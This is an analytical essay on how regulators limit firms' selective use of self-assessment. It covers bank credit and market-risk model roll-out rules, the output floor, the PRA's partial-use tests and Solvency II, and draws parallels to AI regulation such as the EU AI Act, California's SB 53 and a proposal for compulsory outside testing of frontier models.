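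If the example bank had obeyed the old rule and modelled all three portfolios, its requirement would have been 305. Returning only the developer loans to the standardised approach would now reduce that to 255. The supervisor can refuse only if it finds evidence of arbitrage beyond the saving of 50, such as an internal memo or a weak practical reason for the change, and a bank with competent lawyers will not supply either.

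The EBA also saw a risk in letting banks drop their models. A bank that did so might stop collecting the detailed data behind a model, and would then have to start almost from scratch if it wanted the model again. It might instead keep the model for internal use, where no supervisor would check it and its quality would decline. Supervisors would also lose the modelled figures, which can help them spot default figures that are too low, as with British credit lines.

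The detailed rules on partial use are still unfinished. CRR3 deleted the EBA's mandates to write technical standards on roll-out and permanent partial use. The EBA had asked for this, arguing that its separate standards on how supervisors assess IRB banks already contained suitable criteria. The European Union instead asked only for guidelines on which types of exposure are immaterial, due by 10 July 2028, and the EBA put these in the last of the four phases of its work programme. *EU Banking Supervision Simplification part 2* (Rizk and Orebi, 2026) refers to "draft" technical standards on permanent partial use, but that seems to be a mistake, since the mandate for them no longer exists. Until the EBA issues the guidelines, EU banks and supervisors have no common figure for how much of a class a bank can leave out.

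### The output floor and its limits

Supporters of choice by class can point to the output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can lower its total requirement. The 2017 reforms introduced it to replace Basel II's transitional floor, which was based on the first Basel agreement of 1988. A bank that uses models must also calculate its total requirement using the standardised approach throughout, and the total it has to meet cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of that figure.

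The floor was aimed mainly at bad models. In the consultation that led to it, *Capital floors* (2014), the Basel Committee wanted to limit the effect of model error, make banks' capital ratios easier to compare and stop capital across the banking system from falling too far. The floor does this reasonably well for a bank that models everything. If the example bank claimed its three portfolios needed only 150 in total, the floor would raise its requirement to 217.5, or 72.5 per cent of 300.

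The floor does much less to limit selection. If the bank models only its home loans, its requirement is 60 + 100 + 100 = 260, which is well above the floor of 217.5, so the floor has no effect. A floor on the home loans alone would raise their requirement from 60 to 72.5 and the total to 272.5.

The two loan portfolios still on the standardised approach create this slack, because they count at their full 100 in both calculations. Let *s* be the share of the standardised total that comes from loans the bank models, and *r* the modelled requirement for those loans divided by the standardised one. The bank's total is then 1 − *s* + *sr* times the standardised total, and the floor raises it only if

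*r* < 1 − 0.275/*s*.

| Share of standardised total under models (*s*) | Lowest *r* before the floor takes effect |
|---|---|
| 100% | 72.5% |
| 75% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 33.3% | 17.5% |
| 27.5% or less | 0% |

The example bank, in the fourth row, could model its home loans at as little as 17.5, less than a third of what they need, before the floor had any effect. So the floor is weakest for banks that use their models most selectively, and it also protects those banks least against biased estimates. The EBA acknowledged in a footnote that standardised portfolios dilute the floor in this way.

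Other kinds of risk add to the dilution. Every bank must now use the same standardised method for operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems), so that requirement also counts in full in both totals. If it were 50 for the example bank, the total would be 310 and the floor 253.75, widening the gap between them from 42.5 to 56.25. The European Union also lets member states temporarily lower the standardised weight on low-risk mortgages in the floor calculation, which reduces the floor for the loans on which models already save the most.

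The Committee asked respondents about narrower floors, set separately for each category of risk or each class of exposure. *Appendix I*, an industry response, opposed the whole idea of a floor but preferred a single aggregate one if there had to be one. Risk.net's *Basel opts for aggregate bank capital output floor* reported that the Committee's secretary-general, William Coen, had later confirmed it would choose an aggregate floor, and noted that this gave banks more flexibility in using models.

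A floor for each class would have removed the dilution, but it would not have fixed the shortfall on developer loans, which need 150 when the standardised approach requires only 100. A minimum of 72.5 per cent of that 100 would not bring the requirement up to 150, because no floor set as a fraction of the default can correct a default that is too low.

The incentives are different for a bank already at the floor. Suppose a mortgage lender has a standardised total of 300, of which home loans account for 240, and its model reduces those to 144. Its total would be 204, so the floor raises it to 217.5. Another model that took 3 off its car loans would not reduce that figure. The EBA expected banks in this position to keep the models that save the most and drop those that bring no further benefit. But the floor also lets a bank use some unfavourable models without raising its final total. If a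 model added 10 to the lender's developer loans, the total before the floor would be 214, which is still below 217.5. The lender would have no capital reason to avoid that model, although it would still have to pay to build it.

### Choice as a selling point

Critics can find support for their suspicions in how consultants sell the new rules. d-fine's *IRBA for Everyone*, a pitch to small banks, recommends concentrating on classes that suit internal models and offer "substantial RWA" reductions, typically retail lending. It notes that banks previously had to justify their exceptions and now have extensive options, and it promises case studies of how moving one or more classes to models affects a bank's capital ratio. This emphasis on capital savings is hard to reconcile with a plan "not motivated by" lower capital.

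The brochure is stronger evidence of what consultants think banks will pay for than of what banks do, although d-fine reports that some German institutions are preparing to switch. The usual reply is that a saving is not an abuse if the standardised approach overstates the risk. The bank must also model the whole class and get its supervisor's approval. Banks have the most borrowers and the best data in retail lending, so a bank that cared only about sound measurement would start there too. One of d-fine's examples, a German building society with uniform mortgages and a mixed collection of financial investments, has a good practical reason to model only the mortgages.

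This reply works for the classes a bank chooses to model, but not for those it leaves out. When a bank has good data for a class and a model would also lower its requirement, a supervisor cannot tell which of the two motivated the bank. A supervisor would learn more from classes where the bank has plenty of data and a model would raise the requirement, but choice by class lets the bank leave those out. The reply therefore holds only if the standardised approach is strict enough in those classes.

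An AI developer could ask to assess cyber misuse alone and stay on the default for biological weapons, loss of control and everything else, without giving a reason. It would have to assess cyber misuse for all its models and products, not just those that tested well, on a timetable set by practical limits such as a shortage of qualified testers. In the meantime, it could not lighten its duties by releasing a model through an affiliate that was still on the default. The regulator would need to draw the classes carefully, since a developer might otherwise place a dangerous ability in whichever class had the lighter rules. A single floor across all classes would be impossible because tests, safeguards and delays have no common unit, so each class would need its own. If the default wait before release were 40 days, a floor of 72.5 per cent would prevent self-assessment from shortening it to less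 than 29. Separate floors would avoid the dilution in the banking version, but a developer could still keep the default for biological weapons even if it were too weak.

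## The case for making firms justify what they leave out

British bank regulators have chosen a compromise between full use of models and free choice. From January 2027, a bank that uses its own credit models must use them for every class of loans where the rules allow it, unless it can give one of a few accepted reasons for leaving something out. For the bank with home, car and developer loans, a well-designed test would excuse the car loans, where the default of 100 is enough, but not the developer loans, where the default is 50 too low.

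The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) consulted on its tests in 2022 and published them in near-final form in 2024. *PS1/26* (2026) finalised them on 20 January 2026, with no substantive change to the credit rules. They take effect a year later than planned, partly because the PRA was unsure when other large economies would adopt their own versions. Nobody knows yet how strictly the PRA will apply them.

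### The tests for leaving loans out

The PRA's rulebook divides lending into eight roll-out classes. They largely match the Basel Committee's classes, except that lending to governments must stay on the standardised approach. Under Article 147C, a bank with permission to use the IRB approach must apply it to all eight. Article 150 sets out the exceptions, and a bank needs the regulator's consent for each one. One exception covers some lending within the bank's own group. The others have separate tests for whole classes and for parts of a class.

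A bank may leave out a whole class if any one of these is true:

- The standardised approach does not give a significantly lower requirement than models would.
- The bank cannot reasonably model the class.
- The class is immaterial, meaning that its risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach are at most 5 per cent of the group's total for credit risk.

If a bank leaves out only part of a class, the omitted loans may make up no more than half of the class's risk-weighted assets. The bank must also show either that it cannot reasonably model them or that they are immaterial. The 5 per cent limit here applies to the combined total of everything the bank leaves out of its modelled classes as immaterial.

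The rulebook defines "significantly lower" with a number. A class fails that test if the bank reasonably estimates that its risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach would be less than 95 per cent of the modelled figure. The home and car loans pass, because the standardised approach requires more for them than a model would. The developer loans fail, because 100 is only 67 per cent of 150. They are also far too large to be immaterial, so the bank has to bring them into the IRB approach unless it can show that it cannot model them. (British rules would put many such loans into supervisor-defined categories with fixed weights. Those count as part of the IRB approach, so the comparison works the same way.)

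Selection does no harm if the default is strict enough in every class left on it, and the 95 per cent test comes close to ensuring this. The bank also avoids the cost of modelling classes where the default is already strict. Suppose the bank's home loans were twice as large, requiring 200 under the standardised approach and 120 under a model. The bank would then truly need 365 in total. If each model costs 10, the rules compare as follows.

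| Rule | Classes modelled | Capital held | Capital plus modelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No models | None | 400 | 400 |
| Choice by class | Home | 320 | 330 |
| British tests | Home, developer | 370 | 390 |
| Full use | All three | 365 | 395 |

Choosing by class leaves the bank 45 short of what it needs. The British tests leave it with slightly more than it needs, at a lower overall cost than full use. The bank would still choose to adopt models, since 390 is less than 400.

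With home loans of the original size, however, the bank would not apply. If it did, it would hold 60 + 100 + 150 = 310 and spend 20 on models, compared with holding 300 under the standardised approach. The tests cover only banks that ask to use models, so they have the same weakness as full use.

### Where the numerical tests are weak

The 95 per cent test depends on what a model would produce for a class that the bank does not want to model. The rulebook relies on the bank's own reasonable estimate of this, so the bank has a reason to keep the estimate low. If the standardised requirement is 100, any estimate up to about 105 passes. A bank whose true figure is 110 would have to understate it by only 4 per cent to pass, but for the developer loans the understatement would have to be 30 per cent. The test is therefore much better at catching large savings than small ones. The regulator can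 also compare the estimate with other banks' models of similar loans, if there are any.

Article 150 sets no interval for repeating the estimate. But in *Partial use and reversion to less sophisticated approaches* (2024), the PRA expects a bank to keep a documented policy on what it leaves out and to apply it consistently over time. Under the PRA's *Annex XXII credit risk IRB disclosure instructions*, banks must also publish a description of the types of loans they permanently leave out, so investors and rival banks can notice an odd omission.

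The 5 per cent limit for whole classes has a different weakness, because it applies to each class separately. A bank with £100 billion of credit risk-weighted assets and four classes of £4.9 billion each could leave out all four, or £19.6 billion, as immaterial. If models would have put each class at £7.35 billion, the bank would avoid £9.8 billion of risk-weighted assets and about £780 million of capital. Few banks will have four small classes that the standardised approach understates by so much, but even one or two would matter. Like the EBA's 8 per cent allowance, the limit is also flawed because it measures the omitted loans with standardised weights, which may be too low.

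### The dispute over the 5 per cent limit

Banks objected most to the limit within a class. Older British guidance, such as the PRA's *Credit risk* (2021), used a 15 per cent test for immaterial exposures. The 2022 draft allowed only 5 per cent of each class. *PS9/24*, the PRA's response to the consultation, explains that banks would also be able to leave out loans they could not model, so they needed a smaller allowance for immaterial ones.

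Five respondents said a 5 per cent limit was too low because banks would have to build models for portfolios they considered trivial. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, proposed in *A response to PRA CP16/22* (2023) that banks be free to leave out up to half of every class, by risk-weighted assets, with no further conditions. Failing that, it wanted a limit of 15 per cent and a looser definition of loans that a bank cannot model. It argued that banks could otherwise end up building models "for no purpose other than to meet an arbitrary target", which the regulator would have to spend time reviewing.

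The PRA's draft applied the 5 per cent limit to each class of lending separately, but the final rule applies it to the classes combined. Suppose a bank has £60 billion of risk-weighted assets in mortgages, £30 billion in company loans and £10 billion in other retail lending. Under the draft, it could have left out £3 billion of mortgages, £1.5 billion of company loans and £0.5 billion of other retail lending. A £2 billion mortgage portfolio would have counted as immaterial, while a £2 billion portfolio of car loans would not. Under the final rule, the bank can leave out £5 billion in total across all three classes, so the two portfolios get the same treatment.

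The total allowance in this example is the same as before, but the bank has more choice over how to use it. It could leave out £5 billion of its other retail lending, which is half of that class and so just within the other limit. The regulator counts this flexibility as an advantage because it reduces the work for banks. But it also lets a bank that wants to cherry-pick use the whole allowance on the portfolio where the default is most lenient, although the cumulative limit restricts how much it can gain.

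The PRA refused a higher limit within each class for two reasons. A higher limit would still have treated equal portfolios differently depending on the size of their class, and it might have increased the scope for "cherry picking" to "an undesirable extent".

The second reason is persuasive if the default can be badly wrong. Suppose the bank with £100 billion could fill its whole allowance with loans like those to the developers, for which a model would require half as much capital again. It would avoid about £200 million of capital with a 5 per cent allowance, about £600 million with 15 per cent, and about £2 billion if it could leave out half of everything. A real bank is unlikely to find that many underweighted loans, but UK Finance's main proposal would have let it look for them without giving any reason.

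UK Finance had a better argument about foreign subsidiaries. Britain's use test requires a bank to rely on its models in its own lending decisions as well as for calculating capital. A group that models a foreign subsidiary's loans solely to satisfy the British regulator may fail that test. The PRA's rulebook partly addresses this by letting a group use models that an overseas regulator has approved for retail and small-business loans in certain countries, up to 7.5 per cent of the group's credit risk-weighted assets.

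Another respondent complained about having to monitor small classes to keep them below 5 per cent, and wanted a warning threshold with a higher limit above it. The PRA refused this too. A bank that goes over the limit can reduce its lending in the class or apply to add the class to its roll-out plan.

### When a bank says it cannot model a class

The three tests for a whole class are alternatives, so a bank that cannot model its developer loans may keep them on the default even though the default requires 50 too little. The shortfall is then as large as under free choice. The strength of the British approach therefore depends a good deal on how hard it is to prove that a class cannot be modelled. (An AI developer might be able to make that claim about most of its risks.)

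The PRA's rulebook accepts three grounds. One is that a bank lacks enough data and has no reasonable prospect of getting it in good time. A bank can't use this ground if the data is missing because it broke earlier record-keeping rules, which prevents the most obvious abuse. But a bank that met those rules and never tried to collect more data may still qualify, depending on what the supervisor thinks it could reasonably have obtained.

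Another ground is that the nature and complexity of the loans prevent a bank from developing a compliant model. UK Finance wanted to widen this ground to cover any case where a bank did not expect its model to meet all the requirements. A bank could then have cited its own expectation of failure as a reason not to try, although it would still have had to convince the supervisor.

The last ground applies where the IRB approach would not rank loans by risk, or measure that risk, significantly better than the standardised approach. It has little to do with a bank's ability, and used sensibly, it saves banks from building pointless models. For the developer loans, a model that correctly replaced 100 with 150 would surely measure risk significantly better, so the ground should not apply. A bank could still argue that its model would be too uncertain to count as an improvement, and this claim would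 be hard to disprove before anyone had built the model.

The regulator could not simply require a bank to pass both the modelling test and the 95 per cent test, because a bank with no model has no reliable figure to compare with the standardised risk weight. But a rough range may be enough. For the earlier bank with 200 large borrowers and no defaults, the plausible risk weights ran from about 14 to 49 per cent, which is far too wide for setting capital. Even so, a standardised weight of 100 per cent is clearly strict enough, and the loans can safely stay on it. A standardised weight of 20 per cent might be too low, which gives the supervisor grounds to ask for extra capital.

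The PRA has acknowledged that the standardised risk weights, which apply by default, can be too low for loans that are hard to model. It bars banks from modelling their lending to governments, but in the same policy statement it warned that the standardised weights for this lending could understate the risk. It planned to consult on additional capital to make up for that.

The rule for parts of a class creates a smaller problem, because it lets a bank leave out no more than half of the class. A bank that can model only 40 per cent of a class cannot use the rule to leave out the other 60 per cent. It may have to argue that the whole class cannot be modelled, and then its supervisor also loses a sound model for the 40 per cent.

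### Returning to the default

A bank that wants to stop using a model has to meet several conditions at once. Under Article 149 of the PRA's rulebook, it must show that:

- it is not proposing the change in order to reduce its capital requirement
- the change is necessary because of the nature and complexity of its exposures of that type
- the change would not materially harm its solvency or its ability to manage risk
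- it would either return all its lending to the standardised approach, or still satisfy the rules on roll-out and partial use afterwards.

The last condition gives the supervisor a firmer test than the bank's motive. If the example bank had modelled all three portfolios and wanted to return only the developer loans to the default, an EU supervisor could not refuse during the transitional period merely because this saved 50. In Britain, the bank would have to show that it had another purpose, and the developer loans would also have to pass one of the tests for partial use. They fail the 95 per cent test, so the bank would have to prove that it could no longer model them.

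The same test makes it difficult for a bank to use models only in good years. The earlier portfolio needed 80 in good years and 120 in bad ones. In a bad year the bank would want to leave its model, but it would fail the 95 per cent test because the standardised requirement of 100 is only 83 per cent of 120. In a good year it would pass the test but would not want to leave.

A bank that returns everything to the standardised approach does not have to pass the partial-use tests. The example bank could go from 305 to 300 if it persuaded the supervisor that it met the other conditions. This matters less, because the bank would lose its favourable models along with the unfavourable one.

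One respondent asked the PRA to make a bank's ability to model its loans the main test for both reversion and partial use. The PRA declined, saying it needed the existing criteria to stop firms switching approaches to "optimise capital requirements over time". It will consider ability to model when deciding whether a change is necessary, and will also consider the one-off costs of adapting to the new rules. Those costs are real, but banks could cite them to justify dropping a model during the changeover when they may also want to save capital.

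Similar rules cover the choice between the full IRB approach and the lighter foundation version. For some kinds of company and specialised lending, a bank that uses the full version may not permanently keep the foundation version for other loans to lower its capital requirement. This addresses the Basel Committee's old worry that banks would pick and choose among inputs as well as portfolios.

### Choosing trading desks

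Banks have a similar choice when they calculate the capital they hold against losses from changes in market prices. Their trading is divided into desks, groups of traders who each run one line of business, such as government bonds or currency options. Under the Basel Committee's 2019 market-risk standard, a bank that wants to use its internal model must seek permission for each desk. It must name the desks it wants to include and those it wants to leave out, and explain its choices in writing.

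The bank may not leave a desk out of the model on the grounds that the standardised approach would give that desk a lower capital requirement. A desk that the bank does not nominate cannot use the model for at least a year after the latest model approval.

The ban on capital-driven omissions is stricter than the British test for loans in one respect, because it has no 5 per cent tolerance. But it depends on the bank's reason, not the size of the saving, so a bank that would save 30 per cent by leaving out a desk may do so if it has another convincing reason, such as poor price data. A supervisor who doubts that reason has to judge the bank's motive, as with the roll-out plans for loans.

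The one-year exclusion applies regardless of motive. A bank that leaves a desk out of its model while markets are turbulent, when the model would produce a high figure, cannot add the desk as soon as markets calm down. This makes switching less profitable, but it doesn't stop a bank from leaving a desk out permanently.

Under the standard, a bank may also be able to remove a desk from the model after nominating it. Each desk must keep passing tests that compare the model's results with the desk's actual gains and losses, and a desk that does badly enough goes back to the standardised approach. A bank that regretted nominating a desk could save capital by letting the model deteriorate until the desk failed, but this would be risky because a supervisor might start to doubt the bank's other models.

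Under the standard, desks in the model need to account for only 10 per cent of the bank's market-risk requirement, whereas German banks had to reach 92 per cent for loans under the old full-use rule. A bank can therefore leave most of its trading outside the model if it has acceptable reasons.

British banks will soon have to make these choices. The PRA's *Appendix to PS1/26* provides for permission for individual trading desks under the new market-risk rules, and the rules on models start on 1 January 2028. According to the PRA's *Basel 3.1 permissions*, existing permissions for market-risk models will not carry over, so a bank that wants to keep using models has to apply again.

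### Insurers and the power to compel

Unlike these rules, one in European Union insurance law can make a firm assess its own risks even if it never asks to. The Solvency II Directive of 2009, which insurers have applied since 2016, lets an insurer calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula, its own internal model or a mixture of the two.

Article 113 covers partial internal models, which combine an insurer's own model with the standard formula. The insurer must properly justify the model's limited scope. The resulting capital requirement must reflect the insurer's risks more appropriately, and the model must fit together with the standard formula. If the model covers only part of a category of risk, the supervisor may also ask for a realistic plan to extend it to most of the insurer's business in that category.

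The condition about the resulting requirement could be a strong defence against selective adoption, because it applies to the combined result. The example bank's true requirement is 305. Modelling only its home loans would move its requirement from 300 to 260, further from the right figure, even though the home-loan model is accurate. A supervisor applying the condition strictly could refuse the model on those grounds. But the supervisor would need some idea of what the developer loans required, and the bank has not modelled those.

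The requirement to justify limited scope is vaguer than the British tests. Article 113 has no equivalent of the 95 per cent threshold and no list of acceptable reasons, so much depends on the supervisor. Article 117 similarly allows an insurer to return to the standard formula only in duly justified circumstances and with the supervisor's approval. Unlike British banking rules, it does not explicitly rule out doing so to save capital, although a supervisor could reasonably take that view.

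Under Article 119, the supervisor may require an insurer to use an internal model if the standard formula is inappropriate because the insurer's risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions. The supervisor must give reasons, and can apply the requirement to the whole calculation or only to the relevant categories of risk.

If the example bank stayed on the standardised approach and held 300, a bank supervisor with this power could require it to model the developer loans alone. The bank's requirement would rise to 100 + 100 + 150 = 350, and it would spend 10 on the model. It would then be worth spending another 10 to model the home loans, since that would lower the requirement to 310. The bank would therefore have a reason to model both portfolios even though the supervisor required only one, and the total would end up close to the 305 it needs.

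The supervisor's power to require a model is limited by its information, because it has to show that the standard formula is a poor fit for a firm that has not modelled the risk in question. A reluctant firm may also take years to build the model, and may build one that produces a low figure. Article 37 of the directive partly addresses this by letting the supervisor impose extra capital while the insurer develops a required model, or where requiring one would be inappropriate or has not worked. For a risk that nobody can model well, the extra capital may be more useful than the model.

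| Rule | Move it blocks | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| British 95 per cent test for a whole class | Leaving out a class because the default is much cheaper | The bank supplies the estimate, and can save up to 5 per cent in each class |
| British "cannot reasonably model" test | Leaving out a class or part of one without a practical reason | The bank passes even if the default is too lenient |
| British 5 per cent limit for a whole class | Calling a large class immaterial | Several small classes can each qualify, and standardised weights may understate their size |
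| British limits on leaving out part of a class | Modelling only a favourable minority of a class, or leaving out many small portfolios | The bank can spend its whole 5 per cent allowance where the default is most lenient |
| British rule on roll-out order | Scheduling favourable classes first in order to save capital | Practical reasons can hide the motive, and the rule sets no fixed deadline |
| British reversion tests | Dropping a model when its requirement rises | Returning all lending to the default avoids the 95 per cent test |
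| Basel ban on capital-driven desk omissions | Leaving out a trading desk because the default is cheaper | The supervisor has to judge the bank's motive |
| Basel one-year exclusion for desks | Moving a desk into the model as soon as that becomes cheaper | A desk can stay out permanently |
| Solvency II, Article 113 | Using a partial model without justifying its scope | The article gives no numerical test or list of acceptable reasons |
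| Solvency II, Article 117 | Returning to the standard formula at will | "Duly justified" leaves much to the supervisor |
| Solvency II, Article 119 | Avoiding an unfavourable model by never applying for one | The supervisor must first show that the standard formula fits badly |

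## The case for letting the regulator decide which risks are open to self-assessment

Under most of the rules described so far, a firm chooses which risks to apply to self-assess, and the supervisor then argues with it about the rest. The supervisor must judge estimates and excuses from a better-informed firm. A regulator could avoid that argument by listing the risks that every firm must self-assess and those that no firm may. Firms would then no longer apply for self-assessment or choose which risks to leave out.

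Bank regulators have adopted half of this idea by barring banks from using their own models for some kinds of risk, and AI laws have mostly adopted the other half by naming risks that every large developer must assess.

### Where the Basel Committee withdrew models

In *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016), the Basel Committee proposed to end internal modelling where it judged that banks could not estimate the inputs reliably enough. According to Central Banking's *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling*, this would have barred banks from using the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for shareholdings, loans to banks and other financial institutions, and loans to companies with more than €50 billion in assets. Where banks could still use models, the Committee wanted minimum values for their estimates and tighter rules on how to make them.

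The Committee's main reason, as quoted in Banking Day, was that the financial crisis had shown that banks cannot model every credit risk reliably or consistently enough to set capital. The bank in the earlier example, with 200 large borrowers, could expect about one default in five years, so it would need about a century of lending to see twenty.

The final rules of December 2017 were milder. They closed the IRB approach completely only for shareholdings. A bank can still estimate how likely another bank or a large company is to default, but the supervisor now sets the figure for how much the lender would lose. Banks can also still use models for specialised lending.

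Required capital is proportional to the supervisor's figure, which is 40 per cent for an ordinary unsecured loan to a company. A bank that used to estimate 20 per cent therefore now needs twice as much capital, other things being equal. The Committee had good reason to withdraw this estimate first, because a bank learns something about the chance of default from every borrower that keeps paying but learns about losses only when a borrower defaults.

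The Committee also stopped letting banks use their own models for operational risk, which Basel II had allowed. A single fine for misconduct can exceed many years of ordinary losses from fraud and computer failures, so a bank's own records are a poor guide to the next fine. The Committee believed the losses banks suffered around the financial crisis had shown how hard this risk was to model.

It is hard for a bank to manipulate which company loans the restriction covers. The Basel Committee counts a company as large if its group's annual revenue, taken from audited accounts and averaged over three years, is above €500 million. A bank cannot change that figure by managing the loan differently, whereas it can sometimes move a loan between the small-business and retail categories that way.

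### What changes when a class is closed

The earlier example of three banks that need 60, 100 and 140 in capital for the same type of loan shows the main advantage. If the regulator bars banks from using their own models for that type of loan, the safest bank cannot opt out of the default capital requirement, so the regulator does not have to keep raising it. A default of 100 per bank then gives the 300 that the three banks need in total.

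The result is still crude, since the riskiest bank holds 40 too little capital and the safest holds 40 too much. Banks may also shift towards riskier loans, which earn more interest and require no more capital. The supervisor can correct the worst cases with extra requirements for individual banks, but only after identifying them.

Closing a class of risks to self-assessment does not fix a default that is too low for everyone. Suppose the regulator decides that loans to property developers are too hard to model and leaves home and car loans open. If modelling is free, the bank with all three portfolios holds 255, the same as if it had chosen for itself which portfolios to model. The regulator has to raise the default for developer loans to 150 to bring the bank up to the 305 it needs. But because those loans are closed to modelling, raising the default does not drive the safer lenders out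 of it.

The Committee's list also lets a bank choose what to model within each class that remains open. A bank can decline to model its mortgages, and within specialised lending it may model project finance while keeping the supervisor's fixed categories for property. To remove the firm's choice entirely, the regulator would also have to say where self-assessment is compulsory. EU insurance supervisors can require individual insurers to self-assess, but the Basel rules have no equivalent.

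### The information that supervisors lose

Banks and their advisers disliked the 2016 proposal. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a column in a financial trade publication, argued that supervisors already reviewed models and rejected those they did not believe, and learned about a bank's assumptions in the process. It also defended differences of opinion between banks, on the grounds that banks that disagree about a risk are less likely to make the same mistake, and that assets can move to whoever most wants to hold them. The column argued that the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without weighting them for risk, was a sufficient safeguard against models that understated risk.

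Its prediction that the Committee would end up abolishing models has not come true. But the point about information is sound, because British regulators relied on other banks' models to spot that the standardised figure for cancellable credit lines was low.

A regulator can keep some of this information by requiring firms to assess a closed risk and report the result, without letting the result reduce their obligations. A firm then has less reason to understate the risk, but also less reason to pay for a good assessment. The EBA's worry that banks would let unused models deteriorate applies here too, so the regulator would have to check the quality of the assessments.

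### Who checks a system under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it is used in one of eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 43 of the Act sets out who checks that a system meets the requirements.

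In seven of the eight areas, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) always checks its own system without any outside body. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, it may do so only if it has followed either specifications from the Commission or harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has endorsed. If it has followed neither, or only part of a standard, it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.

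This arrangement is stricter than a bank's choice of class, because a biometrics provider faces the outside check by default. At present it could hardly avoid that check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns providers' quality management. More standards may exist by December 2027, when the rules for the eight areas begin to apply.

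The provider can usually choose its notified body, which might let it look for a lenient one. It cannot choose if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, because a public authority then does the assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, restricts that choice further. It makes the Commission responsible for any outside check required before the sale of systems that its AI Office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendment also tightened the wording for products. If product law lets a manufacturer skip an outside check by following harmonised standards, it may do so only if it has also followed standards or specifications covering the AI requirements. The product rules apply from August 2028.

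The Commission may later extend outside checks to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-checks are working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the outside checks. This lets it change who does the checks without waiting for a new law, though a shortage of notified bodies would be a reason to keep the self-checks.

Under Article 43, a provider that checks itself decides whether it has met a fixed set of requirements, whereas a bank's model determines how much capital the bank must hold. A dishonest provider can still pass a system that should fail, but it does not get lighter requirements by reporting a low risk.

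### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Article 6 lets a provider's own assessment of risk determine its obligations. If a provider's system falls in one of the eight areas but the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply. A tool that puts job applications into a common format might qualify, but one that profiles applicants and ranks them would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

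The provider does not need permission, but it must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment simplified registration but kept these duties. If an authority disagrees with the assessment, it can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

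In the notation used for banks, *S* is the full set of high-risk duties, *M* is little more than the registration, and *c* is the cost of writing the assessment. A provider will claim the exemption wherever it can defend the claim. Authorities can challenge the claim afterwards, but they have to notice the system among the many in the database. A provider that wrongly leaves its system out of the database is even harder to catch.

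For products, the amendment made the provider's own description less important. The European Union's definition of a safety component excludes AI that a product uses only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but a system whose failure would endanger health or safety counts as one whatever its purpose. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the requirements by calling a dangerous function a convenience.

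### Laws that name the risks

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have a separate chapter in the AI Act. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. It names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

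- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A signatory cannot drop one of these because the result might be inconvenient, but it chooses many of its own methods and sets its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, subject to review by the AI Office. A developer that does not sign must still by law assess systemic risks. It must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting that duty, and it has no standard package of tests and safeguards to rely on.

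The code gives signatories less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines the risks in the statute. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act also defines the risks in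 the statute, and they too involve mass-casualty weapons and serious crimes by a model acting largely on its own.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses these risks, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

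A California developer that does not produce a framework breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. As in the EU, it cannot opt for a default set of safeguards instead. This prevents the selective adoption seen in banking, where banks can stay on a standardised approach. But the developer still controls the thresholds. If it wants lighter duties on biological weapons, it can set a high threshold for that risk and truthfully report that its model falls below it.

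SB 53 also resembles the compromise for keeping information about bank risks that are closed to self-assessment. Singer and colleagues see the law as a way to produce evidence for later, firmer rules. The developer has to disclose an assessment, but the law contains no stricter requirements that a good result could exempt it from.

### Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside testing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants American law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for federal legislation, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in more detail. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training one of the most advanced models or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.

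Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test each model for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other important national security matters. The government could block a release, or stop internal training or use, if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as employees. The remaining principles would limit how far AI can speed up its own development and how fast the whole industry advances.

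Under this plan, a developer would not choose the risks or decide whether to face an outside test. Its own assessment would supplement the test, not replace it, so the developer would gain nothing by assessing only its favourable risks. It would also gain little by assessing any of them especially well, although the Basel Committee originally allowed internal models partly to give firms a reason to assess their risks well.

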